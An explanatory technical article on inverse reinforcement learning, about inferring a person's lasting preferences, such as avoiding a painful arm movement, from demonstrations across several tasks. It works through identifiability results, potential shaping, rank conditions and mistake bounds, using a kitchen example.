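# Inferring task-independent preferences from demonstrations across several tasks

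## What does it mean to infer a preference that holds across tasks?

Inferring task-independent preferences from demonstrations is a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the area of machine learning concerned with inferring people's aims from their behavior. A program, called the learner, watches a person carry out several tasks. Each task has its own goal, but the person brings the same concerns to all of them, such as avoiding pain or keeping things intact. The learner has to separate these concerns from the goals so that a robot can respect the person's concerns in a task they haven't demonstrated.

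*Assistive Healthcare Robotics and Preference Learning* (Woodworth, 2020) calls a preference *local* if it concerns how to do one well-defined task, and *global* if it goes with the person from task to task. Suppose someone with a stiff shoulder stretches in the morning, cooks at noon and tidies the kitchen in the evening. The shoulder, stretching and cooking come from *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics* (Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues, 2018), whose intended application is a home-care robot. While cooking, the person takes a pan from the low counter instead of the one on the high shelf. They may do this because the recipe also needs the chopping board, which is on the counter, in which case the choice doesn't help predict what they will do in the evening. Or lifting an arm may hurt, in which case the choice helps predict much of what they do all day. A camera would record the same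 movement in both cases, so the recording of that movement alone wouldn't show whether the preference is local or global.

### A kitchen in numbers

The usual model of such behaviour is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a discount factor. In the kitchen example, the four states are the middle of the room, the low counter, the high shelf and the stove. From the middle, the person can go to the counter or reach up to the shelf. From either place, the person goes next to the stove and stays there.

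The transition probabilities, or dynamics, give the chance of each next state after each action. Here every action works with probability 1. If reaching for the shelf failed one time in ten, it would lead to the shelf with probability 0.9 and leave the person in the middle of the room with probability 0.1. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, for instance "from the middle, go to the counter". The reward is a number for each state, positive for what the person wants and negative for what the person avoids. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the first step, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10.

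State occupancy is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state. The policy that goes by the counter spends 1 of the 10 discounted units of time at the counter and the other 9 at the stove, so its occupancies are 0.1 for the counter, 0.9 for the stove and 0 for the shelf.

Real kitchens have far too many states to list, so researchers describe each state by a few features. Three will do here: arm above shoulder height, at the low counter, at the stove. The feature expectations of a policy, written μ, are the expected discounted sums of these features:

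$$\mu_{\text{counter}} = (0,\,1,\,9), \qquad \mu_{\text{shelf}} = (1,\,0,\,9).$$

Now suppose, as Abbeel and Ng did in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights ω. The weights do not change over time, so they come out of the sum, and the expected discounted reward of a policy π is a dot product:

$$\text{expected reward of } \pi \;=\; \omega^{\top}\mu(\pi).$$

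With weights (−2, 0, 1), a raised arm subtracts 2 and each step at the stove adds 1, so the counter scores 9 and the shelf 7. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same identity with one feature per state, so the occupancies replace μ. The identity lets us write "this person preferred that behaviour to this one" as a linear inequality in the unknown weights.

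### Why one task is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs the calculation backwards, from behaviour to reward. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), named its central difficulty degeneracy: a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. In the toy kitchen one can write the whole set down. Going to the counter is optimal whenever its dot product is at least as large as the shelf's, and since the two vectors of feature expectations differ only in their first two entries, this reduces to

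$$\omega_{\text{counter}} \;\ge\; \omega_{\text{arm}}.$$

From the lunch, we can infer only that the weights satisfy that inequality. The sore-shoulder weights (−2, 0, 1) do. So do the weights (0, 2, 1), which describe a healthy shoulder and a recipe that needs the counter, and which give totals of 11 and 9. The weight on the stove doesn't appear in the inequality, so it could be −100. The weights (0, 0, 0) also satisfy the inequality, because every policy then ties for best. Woodworth points out that a uniform reward remains a candidate whatever the person does.

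Watching more lunches helps only a little. Many methods assume a soft-optimal policy, which maximises reward plus an entropy bonus (extra value for varied choices), so better actions are more likely but not certain. With the standard unit bonus and a gap of 2 between the options, the person picks the counter about 88% of the time. The all-zero reward predicts an even split, so the observed frequencies rule it out. But the sore shoulder and the counter-bound recipe both predict 88%, so even a thousand lunches would not distinguish them. Economists face the same limit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that, under matching conventions, soft-optimal choice produces the same behaviour as the economists' dynamic discrete choice model, in which random shocks to the payoffs explain why people's choices vary.

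The two explanations differ in a particular way. Potential shaping is a change to the reward that leaves optimal behaviour as it was under given dynamics, whatever else the reward contains. Ng and colleagues described it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). One assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state, and adds to the reward of each step the discounted potential of the state entered minus the potential of the state left. In the notation of Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a step from s to s′ by action a gets

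$$R_2(s,a,s') \;=\; R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along any path, the terms added at successive steps cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. If Φ is −2 in the middle of the room and 0 elsewhere, every path gains exactly 2, so the totals of 9 and 7 become 11 and 9, and the sore-shoulder reward becomes the recipe reward.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with the dynamics and starting distribution fixed, two rewards yield the same soft-optimal behaviour exactly when they differ only by potential shaping or in situations that never arise.

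The qualifier "under given dynamics" matters here because rewards in the kitchen attach to states. An extra term that attaches to steps, as in the formula, is harmless under any dynamics and from any starting state, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also records. But "plus 2 at the counter and plus 2 at the shelf" amounts to shaping only in this layout. Suppose someone leaves a pan on the stove, so the person can go straight there. The direct route is worth 10 under both sets of weights. The person with the sore shoulder now skips the counter, which is worth 9, while the cook who needs the chopping board still goes there for 11. This one change to the room separates explanations that no amount of watching could separate before. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) makes the same point with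 two small grid worlds that share their features but differ in layout. A reward taught in one of them transfers to both, while teaching only in the other leaves several candidate rewards, even with unlimited feedback.

This ambiguity hardly matters for copying a person in the same task. Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert, by the expert's own standard, without recovering the expert's reward. More generally, Skalse and colleagues say that ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. In a new task, those rewards often lead to different results. For example, a robot that had settled on the recipe explanation would hand the person a plate to put on the high shelf.

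### Three ways to model several tasks

The simplest approach gives every task a separate reward and solves each problem alone. The ambiguity then recurs in every task, and the learner starts from nothing whenever a new one comes along. Several methods soften this by tying the rewards together:

- Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, relate the tasks through a shared prior, a probability distribution over what the rewards might be.
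- *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis* (2017) posits an inherent baseline reward in the person, around which the reward for each task varies.
- Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build many rewards out of a few common components. Their "tasks" are really different agents in one environment, such as commuters who weigh speed, cost and crowding differently.

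The 2017 baseline reward comes close to a preference that holds across tasks. The other two usefully pool information, but they do not aim to identify which part of a reward would still apply if the goal changed.

The opposite approach fits one reward to the demonstrations from all the tasks. This fails for the person with the bad shoulder, who raises an arm during the morning stretches but avoids raising it at lunch. No single weight on "arm above shoulder height" accounts for both, unless the features also record which task the person is doing. If they do, the reward has to describe every goal in every task, and Woodworth and colleagues object that learning such a complex reward would take a huge number of demonstrations.

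The third approach, and the one that most of the work on lasting preferences has taken, splits the reward in two:

$$Y \;=\; \theta + R.$$

Here θ is the shared preference, the same in every task, and R is the task reward, which states the goal of one task. The person acts on the sum Y. Woodworth and colleagues add a task weight k for how much the person cares about each goal, so that the weights for task i are

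$$\omega_i \;=\; \theta + k_i R_i.$$

Suppose the learner knows the task rewards, and set θ to 0 for the low counter. In the evening, the plates belong on the high shelf. The task reward is 1 for putting them there and 0 for leaving them on the counter, and the person leaves them on the counter. So 1 + θ for a raised arm is at most 0, which means the penalty for raising an arm is at least 1. This rules out the healthy shoulder. In the morning, a physiotherapist's routine has a task reward of 3 for an overhead stretch and 0 for skipping it. The person does the stretch, so the penalty is at most 3. Together, the two tasks place the penalty between 1 and 3. The upper limit depends on the task weight k. If the person cares only half as much about the routine as the learner supposed, k is 0.5 and the upper limit falls to 1.5.

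The split has a price. It assumes that concerns and goals simply add, so a raised arm costs the same whether the hand is empty or holding a full pan, unless the features distinguish the two. And it needs outside knowledge of the task rewards. If every R is completely unknown, one can add any vector v to θ, subtract it from every R, and leave each sum unchanged:

$$(\theta + v) + (R_i - v) \;=\; \theta + R_i.$$

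No behaviour in any number of tasks could then distinguish the person's lasting concerns from the task goals. Inferring R therefore requires some further constraint, and the methods differ mostly in which constraint they use.

### Where the problem came from

IRL began with aims other than safety. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to infer rewards in order to model how people and animals learn, and to give an artificial agent a reward from which it could learn to behave well. They also thought that a reward often describes behaviour more compactly than a policy does.

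Amin and colleagues introduced the additive split in 2017 and linked it to AI safety. In their example, a person gets coffee, drives to work and deals with colleagues, all while wanting to stay healthy, solvent and within the law. Nobody writes those preferences into the goal "get coffee". Similarly, an engineer who programs a car to park can easily reward it for ending up in the space, but the car may then park perfectly while blocking in the cars beside it, because the written goal leaves them out. Woodworth cites a similar case from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a robot's fastest path runs through a vase that no one thought to mention in the goal.

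Safety researchers call this reward misspecification. Amin and colleagues remarked that the articles on it mostly discussed broad ethical concerns and possible research directions, whereas they wanted algorithms for one remedy, in which people write the easy part of the reward, R, and the agent learns the part they take for granted, θ. They say that if the agent knew θ, the concerns of their paper would be solved. That is true in their model, where the person always acts optimally for θ + R. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, split the reward in the same way for a household robot. It is simple to check that the rubbish has gone out, but much harder to list everything else that people expect, such as handling delicate objects carefully, saving electricity and closing cupboard doors.

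Another reason Woodworth and colleagues wanted θ itself is that, in rehabilitation, a learned aversion to raising an arm may give a clinician information about pain.

### What the methods assume

In the original setting, repeated IRL, the learner knows the task reward and dynamics of every task, and each task reward has a fixed weight of one relative to θ. In one version, the learner picks the tasks. In the other, the tasks come from outside, the learner proposes a policy for each, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour whenever the proposal is bad enough. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020), which studies how different people carry out one task in different ways, argues that requiring full task rewards and known weights is unrealistic in most applications. The observational version by Woodworth and colleagues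 drops the corrections and the known weights, and the learner knows only the direction of each task reward, meaning which features the reward concerns and in what proportion.

| Method | Task rewards | Task weights | Does the learner know which task it is watching? | Who picks the tasks | Corrections from the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated IRL, Amin and colleagues | Known | Fixed at one | Yes | The learner, or the outside world | Yes, when the outside world picks |
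| Observational repeated IRL, Woodworth and colleagues | Direction known | Unknown | Yes | The outside world | None |
| Common-sense reward, Glazer and colleagues | Known | Fixed at one | Yes | The researchers | None |
| Shared prior, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf | Unknown | No separate weight | Yes, one task or expert per demonstration | The outside world | None |
| Baseline reward, *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing* | Unknown, near a shared baseline | No separate weight | Yes | The outside world | None |
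| Common components, Tran and colleagues | Unknown | No separate weight | Yes | The outside world | None |

The column on task labels hardly varies, though a robot in a real home would often have to guess whether the person is cooking or tidying. Woodworth and colleagues think this is feasible for distinctive tasks. For other tasks, they point to 2011 work by Babes and colleagues that groups unlabelled demonstrations by the task that seems to have produced them.

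## When does behaviour on several tasks reveal the shared preference?

Some differences between two preferences never affect what a person does in any task. No method can detect such differences, and a robot doesn't need to know about them. Amin and colleagues start by identifying these differences.

They call two shared preferences θ and θ′ behaviourally equivalent if, for every environment and every task reward R, θ + R and θ′ + R have the same optimal policies. An environment here means the dynamics and the starting distribution. The states, actions and discount factor stay the same. A learner that finds any preference equivalent to the person's can act optimally, by the person's own standard, in every new task.

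They show in Proposition 1 that when rewards attach to states, θ and θ′ are equivalent if and only if they differ by the same constant in every state. For the proof, suppose first that θ exceeds θ′ by c in every state. Any policy's occupancies add up to 1, so the extra c raises every policy's normalised score by c, and the best policies remain the best.

If the difference θ − θ′ is not constant, one task can separate the two people. With the task reward R = −θ′, a person with preference θ′ has a total reward of zero in every state, so all policies tie. For a person with preference θ, the total is θ − θ′, which is lower in some state i than in some other state j. In an environment where the person can stay in i or move permanently to j, staying in i is optimal for the θ′ person but suboptimal for the θ person.

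The sore shoulder and the recipe, the two explanations of the kitchen lunch, differ by 2 at the counter, 2 at the shelf and 0 elsewhere. Because this difference is not constant, there must be a task that distinguishes them, and the pan left on the stove provided one.

The known task rewards also fix the scale of θ. If R were always zero, θ and 2θ would produce the same optimal behaviour everywhere. An earlier paper, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), dealt with that case, in which a learner changes only the environment and the scale of θ cannot be determined. When a person gives up one unit of a known task reward to avoid lifting an arm, we can measure the pain in units of that reward, but the measurement is only as accurate as the assumed task weight.

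### A learner that sets the tasks

In Theorem 1 of Amin and colleagues, the learner has full control. The learner builds one artificial environment and uses it for every task. One state is the reference state, where θ is 0 by convention. From any other state, the person can stay or move to the reference state, where they then remain. The person is equally likely to start in any state except the reference state. Only the task reward R changes between tasks, and it is always 0 in the reference state.

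From a state s, staying earns θ(s) + R(s) on every step and leaving earns 0. If the person stays, θ(s) is at least −R(s). If the person leaves, θ(s) is at most −R(s). So the learner can choose R(s) to test the midpoint of whatever interval still contains θ(s), and each task halves the interval. Here is the search for a state the person dislikes, with a true θ(s) of −0.6:

| Task | R(s) | θ(s) + R(s) | The person | Interval left for θ(s) |
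|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.6 | leaves | −1 to 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | leaves | −1 to −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | stays | −0.75 to −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.025 | stays | −0.625 to −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.563 | −0.038 | leaves | −0.625 to −0.563 |
| 6 | 0.594 | −0.006 | leaves | −0.625 to −0.594 |
| 7 | 0.609 | 0.009 | stays | −0.609 to −0.594 |

If θ lies between −1 and 1, the interval after n tasks has length 2/2ⁿ, and its midpoint is within 1/2ⁿ of θ. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore requires seven tasks, which give an error of at most 1/128, or about 0.008, whereas six give 1/64, or about 0.016. Since R can take a different value in each state, each task can narrow the intervals for all states at once, so seven tasks are enough for any number of states. The number of tasks grows like log(1/ε) for a tolerance of ε.

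The count somewhat understates the data the learner needs, because a "demonstration" in this theorem is the whole occupancy vector, which records what the person does from every starting state. With 1,000 states, the seven tasks contain 6,993 separate choices to stay or leave. The last few tasks also require the person to notice small differences, such as a disadvantage of 0.006 per step in task 6. Still, the theorem shows that the additive split does not prevent the learner from finding θ, as long as someone can arrange the right tasks.

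### New goals in a fixed environment

A learner can rarely change the environment, but it may be able to set different tasks within it. Amin and colleagues therefore consider a fixed environment in which the learner chooses the task rewards.

In the extreme case, the person has no influence over the state, like someone on a conveyor belt whose buttons aren't connected to anything. Every policy then has the same state occupancies, so every policy is optimal for every reward, and the person's behaviour carries no information about θ. More generally, if a pattern of rewards v has the same dot product with the occupancies of every policy, behaviour never shows how much of v is in θ. The constant in Proposition 1 is one such pattern, since occupancies always add up to 1.

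To measure how well an environment avoids this, write the occupancy vectors of K policies as the columns of a matrix X, leaving out the reference state so that d rows remain. Subtract the average column from each column. The *spread* of X is the d-th largest singular value of the result, which measures how much the policies differ in the direction where they differ least. Theorem 4 says that if the spread is positive, some sequence of task rewards brings the estimate this close to the truth:

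$$\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_\infty \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon\,\sqrt{(K-1)/2}}{\operatorname{spread}(X)}.$$

Here ε is the loss at which the person starts to object to the learner's proposals. The learner updates by the ellipsoid algorithm, which shrinks a region of candidate preferences after each objection. The number of tasks now grows like d² log(d/ε), so it is no longer independent of the number of states. K can be enormous because it counts policies. But the bound also holds for any subset of the columns, so one can pick a few very different policies.

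The original kitchen has a spread of zero because it offers only two policies, by the counter or by the shelf, and two columns can differ in only one direction. However the learner varies the goals, it finds out only how the counter compares with the shelf. If we add the direct route to the stove, take the stove as the reference state, and leave out the middle of the room, which no policy re-enters, the three columns for counter and shelf are (0.1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (0, 0). Their spread is about 0.058, and the bound is about 17ε. To guarantee θ to within 0.01, the person would have to object to losses as small as about 0.0006. The person spends only a tenth of the discounted time at the counter or the shelf, so even a sizeable error about those places causes little loss in this kitchen. It could cause more in a room where the person has to stand at the shelf all day.

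### Two rooms, or two degrees of patience

Suppose the learner can't choose anything and simply has long records of people whose behaviour is soft-optimal. Such records contain more than strictly optimal behaviour does, because the frequencies of the choices show by how much one action beats another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much more. Their rewards may depend on the action as well as the state. If a person follows the policy π in an environment with transition probabilities T, then the rewards that explain π are those of the form

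$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where λ is the weight of the entropy bonus and v is any function of the state whatsoever. Each choice of v gives one reward, and v is then the value of each state to the person, meaning the total that they can expect from there on. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. They are the potentials of potential shaping with the sign reversed.

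So behaviour in one environment mixes what an action earns now with what it leads to later, and the observer can't separate the two. A second environment with the same reward can separate them. Each environment gives its own formula for r, with its own unknown values v¹ and v². Setting the two formulas equal yields a system of linear equations in 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues proved that if the environments differ enough, the system determines the reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "differ enough" into a test that one can run on a computer. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

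$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1.$$

Here $T^i_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action a in environment i. The rank can't reach 2n, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour.

Both papers assume that the two demonstrators share their entire reward. A person with a lasting preference and changing goals doesn't meet that assumption, but the formulas are easy to adapt when the task rewards and weights are known. Subtracting $R_i$ from each formula leaves θ on the left and puts the task rewards among the known quantities, without changing the matrix. The rank condition therefore determines whether two tasks with different dynamics identify θ.

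A tiny case shows the condition at work. There are two rooms, A and B, and two actions, stay and switch, both of which always succeed. The matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1-\gamma_1&0&1-\gamma_2&0\\0&1-\gamma_1&0&1-\gamma_2\\1&-\gamma_1&1&-\gamma_2\\-\gamma_1&1&-\gamma_2&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and its rank has to be 3. If the two demonstrators have the same discount factor, the last two columns repeat the first two and the rank is 2. If the discount factors differ, the rank is 3.

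The person's patience matters. If shaping uses γ = 0.9 and a potential of 0 in A and 1 in B, it adds 0.9 for switching from A to B, −1 for switching back, −0.1 for staying in B and 0 for staying in A. A person with γ = 0.9 who starts in A gains nothing from a round trip, because they discount the later loss of 1 to 0.9, which cancels the initial gain. A person with γ = 0.5 discounts that loss to 0.5, so they gain 0.4 on every round trip. The added terms would therefore make the less patient person switch back and forth, and an observer who doesn't see this switching can reject those terms.

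A person's patience probably doesn't change between cooking and tidying, so the useful variation for inferring a shared preference is in the dynamics. The dynamics don't have to differ dramatically. Rolland and colleagues used a 100-cell grid in which moves sometimes go to a random neighbouring cell. They recovered a reward that depended on actions, up to a constant, by observing one demonstrator with this randomness set at 20% and another with it at 40%. They also suggest observing a single person whose surroundings change over time, which is close to a home robot's situation.

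### Things the person cannot influence

Rolland and colleagues also proved that no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of the person's actions and the rest of the state. This holds even if the weather follows different patterns in different environments.

Adding a reward that depends only on the weather doesn't change behaviour, because the weather is the same whichever policy a person follows, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. A person who dislikes rain and a person who enjoys it will therefore act identically if they agree about everything else. Their choices can still show whether they dislike *walking* in the rain, because they can decide whether to walk.

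This matters only when a new task makes it possible to control a variable that no one could control before. If someone has never been able to control the noise from the street, their demonstrations can't show how much it bothers them, so a robot that learns to close the window will have no demonstrations of that preference to learn from. This is consistent with Proposition 1, because "all possible tasks" includes tasks in which the person controls the noise.

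A learner often doesn't need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for when demonstrations in two environments are enough to act optimally in a particular third one. It holds when demonstrations in the third environment would not further narrow the set of possible rewards. In a grid with changing wind that no one controls, they could not recover the reward from any number of demonstrators. But demonstrators beyond the fourth added no information, and a reward that fitted the first four produced optimal behaviour under a new wind distribution.

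Knowing the reward's features also helps. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, random productivity shocks make a general reward unidentifiable. But when Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, two environments determined the weights exactly. Methods that describe θ by a few features, such as a raised arm, benefit in the same way if those features include what the person cares about.

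### Why new goals in the same room are not enough

In Theorem 1, new goals alone were enough to pin down θ. When rewards may depend on actions, they are not. Let a person act soft-optimally for θ + R₁, θ + R₂ and so on, always with the same dynamics and discount factor, and let the learner know every R. Now take any potential Φ and define

$$\theta'(s,a)=\theta(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

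In task i, the total reward under θ′ is

$$\theta'(s,a)+R_i(s,a)=\big[\theta(s,a)+R_i(s,a)\big]+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The last two terms are potential shaping and don't depend on i, so they leave the person's behaviour unchanged in every task. Knowing the task rewards therefore can't remove the ambiguity.

By the formula of Cao and colleagues, ideal data from task 1 determine θ + R₁ up to shaping, and subtracting R₁ gives θ up to shaping. Every other task leads to the same set of candidates. More tasks can still reduce the error from limited data. They also help if the person is strictly optimal, since each task then yields only inequalities, but they can't remove the ambiguity from shaping.

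Theorem 1 survives because its rewards depend only on the state. The added terms keep that form only if they come to the same amount for every action available in a state. In the environment of Theorem 1, one action keeps the person in s and the other leads to the reference state, so Φ must take the same value in both. This holds for every s, which makes Φ constant, and only the harmless constant is left. (Amin and colleagues pay the reward on arrival in a state instead of on departure. The algebra changes a little, but the conclusion is the same.)

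Cao and colleagues give the general condition for state-only rewards. If, for every non-constant function of the state, the expected next value depends on the action in at least one state, then a single soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to a constant. The two rooms with "stay" and "switch" meet this condition, so one task is enough to identify a state-only preference there, although no number of goals identifies a preference that depends on actions. The original kitchen does not meet it, because Φ can take any value at the counter as long as its value at the shelf is the same.

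Which experiment is worth running depends on whether pain attaches to a posture or to a movement. If holding an arm up hurts, setting new goals in the same room may reveal how much. If the act of lifting hurts, the experimenter has to move the shelves. Redefining the state to include the last action makes the reward formally state-only, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the larger model fails the condition that Cao and colleagues require.

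The choice between candidates θ′ doesn't matter while the dynamics stay the same, because they all lead to the right behaviour for every new goal. They lead to different behaviour when the dynamics change, for instance because the robot's arms move differently from the person's.

### Rooms that are almost the same

The rank condition either holds or fails, and it assumes that the learner knows the demonstrators' policies exactly. Cao and colleagues warned that the equations must also be well conditioned, since otherwise small errors in the estimated policies lead to large errors in the reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example of how severe this problem can be.

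There are two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The demonstrators receive a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, regardless of the action. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. For any β above zero, the rank condition holds, so perfect knowledge of both policies would identify the reward.

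Suppose the learner infers the exact opposite of the true reward, −1 in state 1. In the first environment the actions have no effect, so the demonstrator's behaviour is also optimal for the reversed reward. In the second, the actions have almost no effect, so the behaviour is nearly optimal for it. Take the action in state 0 that is better under the true reward. With β = 0.01 and a unit entropy bonus, a demonstrator with the true reward would pick it about 50.2% of the time, and one with the reversed reward about 49.8%. Separating those figures by two standard errors would take roughly 50,000 observed choices.

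In a third environment, the person can choose in state 1 whether to stay or go to state 0. With the same bonus, someone who likes state 1 stays about 66% of the time, but a robot with the reversed reward stays about 36% of the time, even though that reward passed almost every check in the first two environments.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different two environments are. The shaping terms that are undetectable in one environment form a subspace of the space of all rewards, like a plane through the origin. With demonstrations from two environments, only the terms in both subspaces remain undetectable. A reward that nearly fits both demonstrators must be near the true one if the subspaces meet at a wide angle, but can be far from it if they are almost parallel. Principal angles generalise the angle between two lines to such subspaces. The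 first is always zero, because constant rewards lie in both subspaces. The second, written α here, is positive exactly when the rank condition holds.

Their main theorem says that if both demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, then a policy trained on that reward is within ε of optimal for the true one, under any dynamics, where

$$\epsilon=\frac{\hat\epsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\alpha/2)}$$

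and η and σ depend on the entropy bonus and the range of rewards. Reducing α from 60 degrees to 6 makes this guarantee about 90 times weaker. A companion theorem covers a single demonstrator. The learned reward then carries over, with some error, to environments in which *all* the principal angles to the original one are small.

The guarantees are nearly useless as numerical bounds because, with the usual entropy bonus, their constants grow exponentially with the planning horizon. For γ = 0.9, rewards up to 1 and a unit bonus, one factor alone is nearly 500 million. The authors note that the guarantees describe the worst case. The dependence on the angle did appear in their experiment, where two demonstrators crossed a grid, one with a north wind and the other with an east wind. Stronger wind made the two environments more different, and the learned reward then worked better under a south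 wind, and also with no wind and the actions' meanings shuffled.

### Recent work on transfer

Later research has looked at how quickly the error falls, what to do about the ambiguity that remains, and which environments to choose. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that for rewards built from known features, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, even if the demonstrations don't cover every state. The error measure ignores differences between rewards that behaviour doesn't reveal, so the fast rate applies only to what one environment can teach. The paper also extends the identifiability results to continuous states and actions.

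Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, transfer a reward from a single source environment to a different target. They can do so because they first resolve the ambiguity with a convention that fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen rule of behaviour. According to Kang, econometrics and machine learning use different conventions for this step. In the kitchen example, the choice of convention changes which preference is inferred. If the weight of the counter is fixed at 0, the observed choices imply a weight of −2 on a raised arm, which attributes them to the sore shoulder, whereas fixing the raised arm at 0 implies a weight of 2 on the counter, which attributes them to the recipe. The lunches are consistent with both, so inferring a lasting preference requires a convention based on real knowledge about the person.

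Hao and colleagues study how best to estimate, given a convention. They solve for the source and target environments together, which cancels the leading effect of one kind of source error, the failure of the estimated values to add up consistently from state to state. Sampling error in both environments remains. The more obvious method, learning the reward in the source and then planning in the target as if the estimate were exact, carries errors in the estimate into the target. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory.

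Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, leave the ambiguity unresolved and choose the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. Suppose the person's penalty for raising an arm is between 1 and 3, and a new task gives a reward of 2.5 for using the high shelf. If the robot has the person use the shelf and the penalty is 3, the person loses 0.5. If the robot rules the shelf out and the penalty is 1, the person loses 1.5. Using the shelf is therefore the safer choice. Its worst-case loss of 0.5 is also the most the person could lose because the robot doesn't know the exact penalty, and a designer can use this figure to decide whether to ask for another demonstration. Many existing methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and don't provide such a figure.

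*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest of these results. The learner again sets the tasks, but now by choosing the dynamics. It has a fixed list of possible dynamics and requests a demonstration under one of them at a time. It first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate, then chooses the dynamics that would add the most information in directions where it still has little. The error across the list is then roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, however long the list is.

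In one test, the list contained 100 random mazes of 49 cells. A version that skipped the initial cycle needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as plain cycling did with 100. This version often picked mazes in which no goal was reachable. In an open maze of this kind, a soft-optimal demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that no reachable cell is better than another.

The method has so far worked only on small, fully listed environments, with a demonstrator who follows the assumed model and the same reward throughout. For dynamics outside the list, Villin and colleagues prove that the error has a second part, from directions that no environment on the list reveals. Only a better list can reduce this second part, however many demonstrations there are.

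## How many mistakes must a learner make when it cannot choose the tasks?

A robot in someone's home usually has to take tasks as they come. In the second version of repeated IRL, Amin and colleagues therefore let "nature" choose the dynamics and the task rewards, and they allow nature to be as unhelpful as possible. Each round has four steps:

1. A task arrives. The learner knows its dynamics, its starting distribution and its task reward R.
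2. The learner proposes a policy.
3. The person compares the proposal with the best policy for θ + R. The loss is the difference in expected discounted reward, scaled so that a reward of 1 on every step forever is worth 1. If the loss is at most ε, the person accepts and demonstrates nothing.
4. If the loss exceeds ε, the round counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best policy.

The learner tries to make few mistakes over an unlimited run of tasks, which is easier than finding θ. If the person wants the same lunch in the same kitchen every day, the learner can copy the demonstration after its first mistake, without finding out whether a sore shoulder or the chopping board explains the person's choices. If the two explanations call for different actions in a later task, the learner may make another mistake, and the correction then narrows down θ.

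### From policies to feature vectors

The expected reward of a policy is a dot product, so the loss is one too:

$$\text{loss}=(\theta+R)^\top(x^\star-x).$$

Here x is the state occupancy vector of the proposed policy and x* is that of the best policy. In every task, the learner has a list of such vectors and must pick the one whose dot product with θ + R is largest. Dynamics matter only because they determine which vectors are on the list.

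The list can be very long. A kitchen with 100 states and two actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰ policies. The learner doesn't have to go through them all, because ordinary planning finds the best policy for any guess at θ. The mistake bound depends on d, the number of entries in each vector, which is also the number of unknowns in θ. It doesn't depend on the length of the list.

This kitchen has 100 states, so with one entry for each state except the reference state, d is 99. If the reward is a weighted sum of ten known features, the feature expectations replace the occupancies and d is 10, however many states the kitchen has.

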